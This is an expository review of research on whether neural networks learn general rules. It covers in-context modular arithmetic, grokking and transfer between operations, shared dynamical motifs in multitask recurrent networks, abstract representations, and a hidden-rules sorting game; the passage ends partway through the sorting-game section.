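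Models often fail when the surface of a task changes but the rule stays the same. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a looping component that learned a computation on rows of symbols. This skill showed almost no transfer to the same computation in words ("Starting from Ben, who holds the token after three handoffs?") until the model also trained on word problems. Nishat (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, found that accuracy on grid puzzles fell sharply when only the size of the grid changed. T5 and GPT-2 had an easier task in this respect, since they trained on 24,155 sentences with B's own words before the test.

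In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) put the contrast into the test questions instead of the training. They trained Qwen3.5-2B to apply stated arithmetic rules to three numbers, x, y and z, and tested it on unseen rules. Training raised accuracy on these from 38.1 to 57.1 per cent, but this may not reflect a general ability to apply rules, because different rules often give the same answer. Suppose a training rule is (x + y) + (y + z), the new rule is (x + y) + max(y, z), and the question is whether the result is above zero. With 3, 4 and 5, both rules give "yes". With 3, 4 and −12, the old rule gives "no" and the new one "yes", so only the second question shows which rule the model is following.

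Lai and colleagues compared each new rule with the training rule that agreed with it most often, using two different sets of training rules:

| Test questions | Gain, first set | Gain, second set |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest training rule gives the right answer | +30.1 | +28.3 |
| The nearest training rule gives a wrong answer | −2.4 | +12.6 |

With the first set of training rules, the model improved only on questions where a familiar rule would have given the right answer anyway. With the second, it also improved on the other questions, though much less, so it may have learned something about applying rules in general. A researcher's conclusion would have depended on which rules happened to be in the training set.

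## Modular arithmetic with some tasks held out

T5 and GPT-2 had already been trained on English before they were trained on the invented grammars, so it is hard to tell how much of the rule they learned during the experiment. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, avoided this problem by training small networks from random weights on many arithmetic tasks, then testing them on unseen tasks from the same family. Networks trained on 256 or more tasks could solve new ones. This is good evidence that training alone can produce a rule, though a narrow one. It is less clear whether learning one operation helps a network learn a related one faster, because later studies found both large speedups and large slowdowns.

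### The setting

Arithmetic modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. Each task is the function z = ax + by mod p for one pair (a, b). He et al. mostly used p = 29, which gives 29 × 29 = 841 tasks.

The network is never given a or b. Its prompt is a sequence of up to 32 examples, each made of x, y and z, and it has to predict each z from what comes before it. Its weights don't change while it processes the prompt, so it has to infer the task from the examples alone, which is called in-context learning.

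The researchers held out some of the tasks and also some of the input pairs (x, y). The share of input pairs that they kept for training is written α. This gives four test sets, and they counted a network as doing well on one if it got at least 75 per cent right. They found four patterns:

| What the network has learned | Seen task, seen inputs | Seen task, new inputs | New task, seen inputs | New task, new inputs |
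|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither new inputs nor new tasks | yes | no | no | no |
| New inputs only | yes | yes | no | no |
| New tasks only | yes | no | yes | no |
| Both | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### One task by hand

Take p = 5 and let the hidden pair be (2, 3), so z = 2x + 3y mod 5. The prompt gives two examples, (1, 1) → 0 and (1, 2) → 3, and then asks for the answer to (3, 2). Suppose that the network trained on only four tasks and memorised a table of answers for each:

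| Task (a, b) | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (1, 2) | Answer to (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), memorised | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 4), memorised | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| (4, 1), memorised | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| (4, 4), memorised | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 3), hidden | 0 | 3 | 2 |

None of the memorised tasks fits both examples. Three of them fit one example each, and the network's answer is wrong whichever table it uses.

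A network that has learned the rule can solve the problem. Between the two examples, x stays the same, y goes up by 1 and z goes up by 3, so b = 3. The first example then gives a + 3 = 0, so a = 2. The answer is 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5.

### How many tasks the networks needed

The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with two, four or six blocks of layers. Six-block networks solved new tasks when trained on at least 256 tasks, about 30 per cent of the 841. With fewer training tasks, they could still do well on new inputs, especially when α was large, but only on tasks they had seen.

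Every network trained for 200,000 steps with the same batch size, so training on more tasks added variety without adding practice. The format and symbols were the same throughout, but familiarity with them can't explain success on new tasks, because networks trained on fewer tasks were also familiar with them and failed.

As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell. He et al. think that a network trained on few tasks stores them all and picks the one that fits the prompt, but that when there are too many to store, it has to work out the task instead. Larger moduli, 37 and 47, required more training tasks.

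Networks needed at least two blocks to solve new tasks, and the two-block networks' training accuracy fell drastically as they gained this ability. Four-block networks were nearly perfect when trained on enough tasks. The six-block network had enough capacity to go back to memorising. With 256 training tasks and α = 0.6, its accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell as training continued. Some four-block networks also lost the ability to solve new tasks, but more training tasks or a larger α prevented this.

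He and colleagues' accuracy maps show the best of three runs, with training stopped early, so they show what these networks can do rather than what they usually do. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the experiment with 32 to 512 tasks and reported medians over four runs. They also found high accuracy on new tasks with seen inputs when there were 256 or more tasks. New tasks with new inputs were harder, and the networks did well on them only with the most tasks and a carefully chosen α.

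The networks learned the rule from examples alone, but the training data also had to be carefully arranged. Every batch contained each task equally often and used the same inputs for all tasks, and the researchers chose training tasks in sets of four that shared values of a and b. Without these measures, the training loss typically stuck at about 3.0, compared with 3.4 for guessing among 29 numbers.

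### How the network combines examples

He and colleagues identified two procedures. In ratio matching, the network uses an earlier example whose inputs are a multiple of the new ones. In the task above, the inputs (3, 1) are 3 × (1, 2) modulo 5, so the answer is 3 times the earlier answer of 3, which is 9, or 4 modulo 5. This takes only one example, but it fails if no earlier example has inputs in the same ratio.

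In modular regression, the network combines several examples. It finds multipliers c₁, c₂, … such that

c₁(x₁, y₁) + c₂(x₂, y₂) + … = (x, y) mod p

and answers with

z = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … mod p

For the inputs (3, 2), both multipliers are 4, because 4 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, 2) = (8, 12), which is (3, 2) modulo 5. The answer is 4 × 0 + 4 × 3 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5, as before, and the network can get this answer without calculating a or b.

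With p = 29, ratio matching can answer about 3 per cent of questions after one random example, about 29 per cent after ten and about 65 per cent after 31. Modular regression can answer every question after two examples, unless one example is a multiple of the other. The two-block network used only ratio matching, which explains why it did worse. The four-block network used ratio matching when it had a few examples and switched to modular regression when it had more.

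Both procedures need multiplication, which the network appears to do by arranging numbers on circles. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 3 and then 1 again, so every number except 0 has a position on a circle of four, counting from 0. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions. For example, 3 is in position 3 and 4 is in position 2. These add up to 5, which is position 1 after a full turn, so 3 × 4 is 2 modulo 5. Modulo 29, the powers of 27 give a circle of 28 positions. One attention head in the two-block network arranged the pairs (x, y) in this way, as small circles of 28 placed around a larger circle of 28. These shapes lost their structure in networks that trained on fewer tasks and couldn't solve new ones.

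Two further results support modular regression. When the prompt contained many examples, the internal signals in the four-block network's last layer became similar for inputs with the same value of ax + by, even though the prompt included neither a nor b. The network still performed well when about 40 per cent of the z values in a long prompt were wrong, which suggests that it combines evidence from many examples instead of relying on two. However, He and colleagues found no clear sign of how the layers carry out the addition, so the evidence for this step is mostly behavioural.

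### Grokking and its reverse

Grokking is a late jump from memorising to generalising, which Power and colleagues described in 2022 in networks trained on modular arithmetic. A network gets all of its training sums right while its accuracy on the test sums is still at chance. Much later, its test accuracy rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the number of steps the network needs to do well on the test sums divided by the number it needs for the training sums. If these are 30,000 and 1,000, the delay is 30.

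A network can fit the training sums perfectly with either a table or a rule. The addition table modulo 97 has 9,409 entries, while the rule needs only the numbers arranged in a circle, with addition as rotation. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked a 48-layer network as it learned modular operations. Its internal representations of the numbers were disordered after 1,000 steps but later formed a ring. By step 100,000, the researchers could bypass the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the network generalises by becoming simpler.

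A common explanation for the jump is weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that work with small ones. It probably helps, but it isn't essential. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks to copy the outputs of a network that had already grokked. These networks grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew. The amount of data also matters. In the same study, networks that learned only from the right answers never grokked when trained on 25 per cent of the sums or fewer.

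He and colleagues' six-block network did the reverse with 256 tasks, generalising first and memorising later. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a convincing account of why this happens. In three other settings, including linear regression, they compared networks with two ideal predictors. Both use the formula

prediction = sum over tasks of (probability of the task given the examples) × (that task's prediction)

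but the memorising predictor sums over the tasks seen in training, and the generalising one over the whole family. The networks' behaviour moved between the two. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, and more so with every extra task. Early in training, networks favoured the simpler one, but the better fit could win in the end. The time until the ability faded grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks.

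The same trade-off exists in the modular tasks. One example is usually consistent with 29 of the 841 pairs, but with only about 9 of the 256 training pairs. A network limited to its training tasks can guess the second answer correctly about one time in 9, against one in 29 for a network that allows for all the pairs. This advantage is small and limited to the first few answers in a prompt, but it persists however long the network trains. In ordinary grokking, the rule and the table both fit the training sums perfectly, so memorising brings no such advantage.

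### Learning a second operation after the first

If a network has learned a rule for addition, it should need less training to learn a similar operation. Jia (2026) tested this in *Beyond Embedding Transfer* by training one-layer networks on a + b modulo 113 until they grokked, then on 2a + b. They reached 90 per cent accuracy on the second task after 1,058 steps on average. Of 12 networks trained from scratch, only 2 got there within 30,000 steps, and the average for all 12 was 27,950, counting each failure as 30,000. Training on addition first cut the steps needed by 96 per cent, or by 76 per cent if the steps spent on addition are included.

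The saving is real, but it is large partly because the baseline was weak. The networks trained on only 20 per cent of the table, which was usually too little for a fresh network to learn 2a + b in the time allowed. Transferring the input codes or the output layer alone helped, but transferring the middle layers alone didn't. This makes sense if the useful part is the clock-like arrangement of the numbers, because 2a + b is ordinary addition once the network has moved a to the position of 2a. Jia rescaled the transferred weights so that their size couldn't explain the gain. But the comparison didn't include a source network trained on a table with shuffled answers, so we can't tell how much of the saving depends on the rule.

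Jia's harder test used the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The source task was to combine two rearrangements, a and b. The target was to combine a, b and the rearrangement that undoes a. These are the accuracies in per cent for two-layer networks, averaged over 12 runs:

| Network | From scratch | After the source task, all layers transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 427,000 weights, four narrow attention heads | 43.3 | 80.0 |
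| 427,000 weights, two wide attention heads | 98.5 | 66.1 |
| 1.64 million weights, eight narrow attention heads | 92.7 | 97.9 |

The first two networks have the same number of weights, yet one gained 37 points from transfer and the other lost 32. A researcher who had tried only the narrow heads would have reported a large transfer gain, although widening the heads would have worked better. Transferring only the input codes and output layer to the network with wide heads did less harm, giving 86.0 per cent. Some transferred networks were also unstable. On 2a + b modulo 113, two-layer networks reached about 98 per cent, then fell as low as 19 per cent during the next 1,500 steps.

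Freezing the transferred part makes reuse harder still. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that frozen number codes from addition let a network learn 2a + b from 30 per cent of the table, while a fresh network needed 50 per cent. But a frozen network trained on addition couldn't learn (a + b)³, which a fresh network could. A frozen network that had grokked subtraction couldn't even be reused for subtraction with new number codes. Since it had already learned subtraction, the failure must come from the way its parts depend on each other. So when frozen networks fail on related algorithms, as in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, this is weaker evidence that they had learned no rule.

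When Singh and colleagues switched a network from addition modulo 113 to addition modulo 107, it learned the new task quickly but immediately forgot the old one. Overlap between the tasks may partly explain the speed, because they have the same answer whenever a + b is below 107, which is true of 5,778 of the 11,449 sums modulo 107. The forgetting suggests that the network hadn't learned addition as a procedure that takes the modulus as an input.

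Grokking doesn't guarantee reusable reasoning outside arithmetic either. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to link two facts, such as a person's employer and the employer's city, then taught them 2,000 new facts. Networks that had grokked could use a new fact as the first link straight away, but failed when it was the second. Other networks had seen more varied combinations during training, so grokking wasn't necessary, and they transferred just as well.

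### How far the rule reaches

In He and colleagues' experiment, the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks only in the values of a and b. With 256 training tasks, each value of a occurs in about nine of them on average, so a held-out task usually pairs values that the network has already seen separately. The network has learned a rule that works for new pairs of a and b, which goes beyond memorizing the training tasks but falls far short of arithmetic in general.

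Suppose the hidden task is multiplication, z = xy modulo 5, which isn't in the family. The examples are (1, 1) → 1 and (1, 2) → 2, and the question is still (3, 2). Modular regression uses the same multipliers as before and gives 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5. The correct answer is 3 × 2 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5. A network that follows the procedure perfectly would therefore get the product wrong, and more examples would only show that no pair (a, b) fits.

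Training on a wider family of tasks can produce a more general rule. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a network on small groups, which are sets with an operation that follows a few laws, as addition modulo p does. The symbols changed meaning between prompts, so the network couldn't store a fixed code for each one. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on unseen groups of eight elements. Its strategies, which didn't involve circles, included recognising the element that leaves others unchanged and ruling out answers that had already appeared in the same row or column.

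The network's accuracy was lower on quasigroups, which keep only some of the group laws, and collapsed on magmas, which need not obey any. One would expect that collapse if the network relies on the laws, since it can't use them to reason about an arbitrary table. But it hadn't mastered all of the laws. It was right only about 60 per cent of the time when a question required it to chain facts using (xy)z = x(yz).

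## Recurrent networks trained on many laboratory tasks

The main evidence that He and colleagues' networks had learned a rule was that they solved tasks they had never seen. Neuroscientists have instead trained one network on many of the tasks that they use with monkeys, then looked inside it for parts that several tasks share. They found such parts, and a trained network can use them for a new task after changing less than 1 per cent of its weights. This is strong evidence that networks reuse components, but it is much less clear that the components are general rules, because networks also share components between tasks that have little in common.

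### The tasks and the network

In a typical laboratory task, a monkey looks at a central point while a cue appears somewhere on a circle around it. When the point disappears, the monkey has to look towards the cue. In a memory version, the cue disappears before the point does, and in an "anti" version, the monkey has to look the opposite way.

In 2019 neuroscientists trained a single network on 20 such tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, simplified the stimuli, which left 15 tasks:

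| Family | Tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2 | Respond towards the cue (Pro) or away from it (Anti) after a go signal, with the cue still visible |
| Memory | 2 | The same, after the cue has gone |
| React | 2 | The same, as soon as the cue appears |
| Decision | 5 | Respond in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli |
| Matching | 4 | Respond to a second stimulus if it matches the first, by angle or by category |

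The network is recurrent, which means that its units feed back into one another and its activity at each moment depends on its activity just before. Write h for the list of all the units' activities and u for the inputs. At each time step

new h = 0.8 h + 0.2 σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b + noise)

where W_rec holds the weights between units, W_in the weights from the inputs, and b a constant for each unit. The function σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), called softplus, keeps its output positive.

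The network has 20 inputs. One signals whether to hold still, four describe stimuli of two types (called modalities), and 15 are rule inputs, one for each task. Only the current task's rule input is on, so the rule inputs don't indicate which tasks are alike, and the network has to learn this in training. The network's three outputs give the direction of the response and whether to respond at all.

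### Dynamical motifs

While the inputs stay constant, the network's activity moves through a space with one dimension per unit until it reaches a fixed point, where it stops. An attractor is a fixed point, or a connected set of them, that draws in nearby activity. Driscoll and colleagues use the term dynamical motif for the pattern of movement around fixed points that carries out a particular computation.

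The network stores the cue's direction using a ring attractor, a circle of fixed points. The cue moves the activity to the point on the ring for that direction, and the activity stays there after the cue ends. During the wait, the ring is orthogonal to the output weights, so the activity doesn't drive the outputs and the network doesn't respond too early. At the go signal, the ring rotates so that the activity drives the outputs.

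A decision boundary instead depends on an unstable fixed point. Activity on either side moves away from this point, like a ball rolling off a ridge between two valleys. In two of the matching tasks, the network uses such a boundary to sort directions into the two halves of the circle. It then stores only the half, with one attractor for each.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks share a motif by changing one task's rule input into the other's in small steps and locating the fixed points at each step. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and its stability did not change. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring, and the two category tasks shared their boundary. Between DelayAnti and ReactPro, the relevant fixed point jumped. The method detects sharing better than it rules it out, because a different path between the rule inputs might have avoided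 the jump.

Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so the sharing probably does not arise only because small networks lack room for separate ones.

### Removing clusters of units

Driscoll and colleagues grouped the units by the task stages in which their activity varied most with the stimulus. They then silenced one group at a time, much as An and colleagues had removed attention heads to find those that helped T5 reuse a grammar.

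Silencing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. The network still responded normally to the cue, but the ring no longer rotated properly towards the outputs at the go signal. Silencing another cluster harmed the anti tasks and left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged. In other cases, silencing a cluster harmed only tasks that used one modality, or that required memory for a category or a direction.

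This is good causal evidence that tasks depend on common parts, but how visible the parts are depends on the type of unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes networks that reached over 95 per cent accuracy on 11 of these tasks. In a comparison of an anti task with a decision task, 74 per cent of units were specialised for one or the other in networks with softplus units, but only 30 per cent were in networks with tanh units, whose activity can be negative. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in tanh networks, but spread across combinations of units, so silencing individual units there could miss them. The boundaries between clusters are also somewhat arbitrary, and for the two memory motifs they had to silence two neighbouring clusters together.

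### A new task through one new input

MemoryAnti requires a network both to remember a direction, as in MemoryPro, and to respond away from the cue, as in DelayAnti. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on the other 14 tasks and then froze every weight except those from a single new rule input. The networks learned MemoryAnti by adjusting only those weights. In a network with 256 units, that is 256 of about 71,700 parameters, or 0.4 per cent.

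They repeated the experiment with less earlier training, using five networks for each condition:

| Earlier training | Learning MemoryAnti from the rule input alone |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | about as fast and as accurate |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | slow and variable |
| None | slow, or failed |

The comparison with untrained networks exaggerates the benefit of pretraining. Each unit in those networks started out connected only to itself, and adjusting one input can't add connections between units. Pretraining on DelayPro is a much better comparison, because DelayPro has the same cues, timing and outputs as DelayAnti but requires a response towards the cue. Practice with this format was not enough, and the networks also needed earlier experience of responding away from the cue. Networks without that experience had to build a new anti motif through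 the rule input, although they still reused the ring for memory.

For a fairer baseline, Driscoll and colleagues held out each of the 15 tasks in turn and compared the pretrained network's performance on it with that of a network trained on that task alone, with all its weights free to change. Early in training, the pretrained network was ahead on nearly every task. Later, it did worse than the single-task network on the two tasks that require matching exact or opposite angles. These tasks had stages whose activity was unlike that of any other task, so there was probably no suitable motif to reuse. ReactAnti was also unusual in this way, but it was easy to learn with either method.

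The late losses come partly from freezing. The network might have caught up if it could have adjusted its other weights after the fast start, so the experiment shows how much the frozen motifs can do but may understate the best that transfer could achieve.

The 2019 network performed the delayed anti task well, without further training, when the researchers turned on the rule inputs for "anti" and "delayed response" and subtracted the one for "immediate response". But it had already trained on that task under its own rule input, so the result shows that the network arranged its rule inputs in a regular way, not that it could solve an unfamiliar task. Combining rule inputs this way failed for the matching tasks.

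### A geometric test of abstraction

A shared motif doesn't show whether the network represents a feature, such as colour, in the same way regardless of the other features. Neuroscientists test this with cross-condition generalisation, in which they train a linear readout on some conditions and test it on others. The readout computes a weighted sum of the units' activity, and the sign of the sum gives the answer.

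Suppose that there are four kinds of berry, which are red or blue and round or long. Here are two ways in which a network could represent them, with one number per unit:

| Berry | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red, round | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blue, round | −1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Red, long | 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue, long | −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

If we train a readout to tell red from blue using only the round berries, the weights (1, 0) work for code A, giving red a total of 1 and blue −1. They give the same totals for the long berries, so the readout also works on a shape left out of training. With code B, the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) separate the round berries equally well, but they give both long berries a total of 0, so the readout does no better than chance on them.

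A readout trained on all four berries can also decode colour from code B, with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), so an ordinary test would detect colour in both codes. Only the cross-condition test shows that in code A a change of colour has the same effect on the activity whatever the shape.

The test can detect an abstract code that an analysis of single units would miss, because no single unit has to stand for colour. Suppose that one unit carries the sum of code A's two numbers and another carries the first minus the second. Red round berries become (2, 0), blue round ones (0, −2), red long ones (0, 2) and blue long ones (−2, 0). A readout that adds the two units gives 2 for red and −2 for blue with either shape.

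### What many random tasks produce

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked whether training on many tasks leads to something like code A. Their networks passed each stimulus once through a stack of layers, with no recurrence. Five hidden variables, like colour and shape but continuous, described each stimulus. A separate network first scrambled these variables into a code in which only about 4 per cent of units responded to any given stimulus. When readouts of this code were trained on one half of the stimuli, they did much worse on the other half.

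The main network then learned a number of yes-or-no tasks from this input. In each task, it had to decide whether a random weighted sum of the five variables was above zero. Johnston and Fusi then picked a new task of this type, trained a readout on the network's activity for half of the stimuli, and tested it on the other half. They also tried to read off the values of the five variables, which is a stricter test because the network had never been trained to report them. They trained ten networks for each number of tasks.

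After training on one or two tasks, the readouts did poorly, since the network had discarded most of what those tasks didn't need. The table shows how many tasks it took to get above 90 per cent on the new question, where guessing gives 50, and to get a good match to the variables' values (r² above 0.8):

| Training tasks | New question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 | 9 |
| "Yes" more common than "no", or the reverse | 9 | 9 |
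| Each question applies to only half the stimuli | 14 | 14 |
| Only one question answered per stimulus | 11 | 14 |

Johnston and Fusi explain this by the overlap between the tasks' answers. Treat each question as a direction in the space of the five variables. If two directions are θ degrees apart, the correlation between their answers is

correlation = 1 − θ/90

The correlation between the answers to two questions is zero when their directions are 90 degrees apart and one third when they are 60 degrees apart. In five dimensions, at most five directions can be at right angles to one another, so the answer to any further question is correlated with the answers to some of the others. The answers to ten questions therefore vary along roughly five main directions, and the simplest way to answer all ten is to represent the five variables themselves.

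Johnston and Fusi then removed this overlap. They cut the range of each variable into two or three parts, which divides the stimuli into 32 or 243 cells, and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. The answers to any two of these "grid" tasks are almost unrelated. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not recover the five variables, even with 15 tasks.

The grid tasks are a good contrast because they keep the stimuli, answer format and number of tasks the same but remove the common structure. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough to produce abstract representations. Some of the tasks, but not all, must also depend on the same variables in a similar way. Networks trained on 15 of the original tasks still had strongly abstract representations when they also learned more than 45 grid tasks.

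The input also matters. With the most tangled inputs, a readout trained to answer a new question on half of the stimuli could still answer it for the other half, but it did no better than chance at decoding the variables' values.

The new questions in the main test came from the same family as the training tasks, as the held-out pairs (a, b) did in modular arithmetic. Johnston and Fusi also tested tasks slightly outside that family, with curved boundaries between "yes" and "no". A readout of the networks' activity learned these quickly, and nearly as well as a readout given the five variables directly.

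### Why more tasks preserve more distinctions

An older argument for sharing concerns the amount of data. In *Learning Model Bias* (2019), n tasks share one representation with W_R weights, and each has its own output layer with W_O weights. Leaving out constants and the desired accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

W_O + W_R / n

With 50 output weights and 10,000 shared ones, the number of weights per task, counting each task's share of the shared weights, is 10,050 for a single task, 1,050 for 10 tasks and 150 for 100. The same theory guarantees that the shared representation will probably suit new tasks from the same source once the number of training tasks, n, is roughly proportional to the number of shared weights, W_R. That could mean thousands of tasks, while Johnston and Fusi needed about eight. The guarantee covers the worst case, so networks often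 do better.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves that an agent must represent the underlying variables in a disentangled way, similar to code A, if it optimally solves many tasks of accumulating noisy evidence. The proof requires the tasks to cover all the variables and to constrain the representation at the same time. The second condition is a problem for the 15-task networks because their rule input identifies the current task, so they can ignore information that only the other tasks would need.

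Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a more general theorem about which distinctions a model has to keep. The theorem covers models that predict the next word, and it treats every context in the training text as a task. A model may "merge" two states of the world, which means responding to both in the same way. Merging adds this much to the lowest prediction error the model can reach:

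extra error = average over contexts of the sum, over merged groups, of (probability of the group) × (disagreement within the group)

Disagreement measures how much the correct next-word probabilities differ between the states in a group, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. The extra error is zero only if no training context distinguishes between the states that the model merges.

In the berry example, suppose that all four kinds are equally common and that the training text depends only on colour. A model that merges round and long berries then has no extra loss. If one context in ten instead requires predicting the shape, the merged model has to guess between two equally likely answers in those contexts. This adds one bit of loss in each, or 0.1 bits averaged over all contexts, so the best possible model must now distinguish the shapes. Dalla Riva also proved that adding tasks can force new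 distinctions but never makes an existing one unnecessary.

The theorem describes the best possible model, which ordinary training may not find. Dalla Riva tested the theory only on very small language models. More importantly for the question of general rules, the theorem covers which distinctions the model keeps, but not how it represents them. Codes A and B both keep all four berries apart, so both reach the minimum error, but only code A passes the cross-condition test.

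*Beyond Task Success* (2026) proves a related result with the same limitation. A fixed representation can support every task in a finite family if and only if everything the tasks depend on can be recovered from it. Code B also meets that condition. Training on many tasks is therefore a good reason to expect rich representations, but expecting them to be abstract as well requires a separate argument, such as Johnston and Fusi's about overlapping answers.

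### Shared parts and general rules

Several tasks can use the same part of a network without that part being a general rule. Driscoll and colleagues give strong evidence that tasks share parts, but Turner and Barak show in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* why sharing alone is weak evidence of a rule.

Researchers trained recurrent networks on pairs of tasks, such as holding one of two values and producing a steady oscillation. Each task had its own inputs and outputs, so the network did not have to use the same activity for both. In one setting, only one task was active at a time and training ignored the other task's output. In nearly all of these networks, a linear classifier could not distinguish the activity for one task from the activity for the other. When training instead required the inactive task's output to be zero, the network kept the activity for the two tasks separate.

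Turner and Barak attribute the sharing to attractors forming one at a time. Once one exists, the recurrent connections draw the other task's activity towards it too. If both tasks can reduce their errors there, nothing in training pushes the network to form a second one. Tasks therefore share an attractor by default, even if they have no rule in common.

They also trained networks to remember a number v and output some function of it, with six different functions. All six tasks used one line of fixed points. Tasks lay close together on it mainly when their functions were similarly steep, whether or not their answers were similar. For values of v between 0 and 1, the two measures of distance can disagree completely:

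| Pair of tasks | Squared difference in answers | Squared difference in steepness |
|---|---|---|
| v and 1 − v | 1/3 | 0 |
| v and v² | 1/30 | 1/3 |

The functions v and 1 − v give opposite answers, but both require the network to remember evenly spaced values. The network efficiently reuses this memory for both tasks, and its linear output weights produce the difference by reading the values in opposite directions.

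The ring attractor in the 15-task network is similar. It can hold any direction and serves tasks with quite different rules, so it works as a general memory for direction. The evidence that the network learned a general rule for responding in the opposite direction is weaker. DelayAnti and MemoryAnti shared an anti motif, but ReactAnti, which has the same rule, had a stage unlike those of any other task. A network with a single general rule for reversing a direction would presumably have used it in all three. The transfer from DelayAnti to MemoryAnti looks more like reuse of a common intermediate step, which counts as task overlap.

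Johnston and Fusi distinguish reusing an operation from representing variables abstractly, and suggest studying the two together. One could train a network on pro tasks in both modalities and anti tasks in only one, then test it on an anti task in the other. In the existing experiments, the anti tasks used both modalities from the start, so the networks never had to apply the reversal to an unfamiliar kind of stimulus.

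## Learning a second hidden rule in a sorting game

Driscoll and colleagues gave their networks every task in the same input format, so they couldn't see how much the reuse of parts depended on that format. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one rule of a sorting game and then on another, using the same rules but writing the board in one of two formats. In one format, training on one of two related rules usually helped networks learn the other. In the other format, transfer was erratic, and some networks took longer to relearn a rule than untrained networks took to learn it. This is good evidence that a transfer gain depends on the input format as well as on what the tasks have in common, though the experiments are exploratory and many of the individual gains are uncertain.

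### The game and its rules

Pulick, Bharti and colleagues introduced the game in *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) as a way to change one aspect of a task at a time. The player sees a 6-by-6 board with a bucket at each corner. In the transfer experiments, each game starts with nine pieces in random cells. A piece is a square, star, circle or triangle, and is red, black, blue or yellow.

The player moves one piece at a time to a bucket. If the hidden rule allows the move, the piece disappears; otherwise it stays where it was. The player gets no other feedback. When the board is empty, a new game begins with the same rule and a new random board.

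Researchers write the rules in a small formal language. For example, (\*, star, \*, \*, 0) lets any star go into bucket 0. The five entries stand for the number of moves allowed, the shapes, the colours, the positions and the buckets, and an asterisk means "any". Rules can also depend on earlier moves.

Mathew and colleagues used 13 simple rules, which they grouped by concept:

| Family | Number of rules | Example | What an allowed move depends on |
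|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket order | 5 | Each piece goes into the next bucket clockwise | The last bucket used |
| Quadrant | 2 | Each piece goes into the bucket nearest its quarter of the board | The piece's position |
| Feature | 4 | Red goes into bucket 0, blue into 1, black into 2, yellow into 3 | The piece's colour or shape |
| Reading order | 2 | Pieces leave from left to right and top to bottom, into any bucket | The positions of all the pieces |

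Small transformers learned the game by trial and error, receiving a reward of 0 for an allowed move and −1 for a refused one. Their input contained the current board and the six most recent successful boards and moves. Some rules can't be learned without this history. When Mathew and colleagues left it out, one type of network could not learn the clockwise rule, because a single board doesn't show which bucket the last piece went into.

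### One board in two encodings

For example, a board might have three pieces: a red triangle in column 1, row 1; a yellow star in column 3, row 2; and a red square in column 1, row 6. The cells are numbered from 1 to 36, starting at the bottom left, so these pieces are in cells 1, 9 and 31.

The feature-centric encoding has one map of the board for each shape and each colour. Every map has 36 digits, one per cell, and a 1 marks a cell whose piece has that feature:

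| Map | Cells containing a 1 |
|---|---|
| Square | 31 |
| Star | 9 |
| Triangle | 1 |
| Red | 1 and 31 |
| Yellow | 9 |
| Circle, black, blue | none |

The object-centric encoding has one row of 20 digits for each piece. If the colours come in the order red, black, blue, yellow and the shapes in the order star, square, circle, triangle, the same board is:

| Piece | Colour | Shape | Column | Row |
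|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1000 | 0001 | 100000 | 100000 |
| Yellow star | 0001 | 1000 | 001000 | 010000 |
| Red square | 1000 | 0100 | 100000 | 000001 |

Both versions contain the same information about the board, since each can be worked out from the other. But in the first, the network has to learn that the 1 for "red" and the 1 for "square" in cell 31 describe the same piece, whereas the second puts them in the same row.

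The outputs differ too. The feature-centric network chooses among 144 moves (36 cells times 4 buckets), and the object-centric one among 36 (9 pieces times 4 buckets). To learn that red goes into bucket 0, the feature-centric network has to connect "red" with bucket 0 separately for every cell. The study therefore compares two ways of presenting the game that differ in both input and output.

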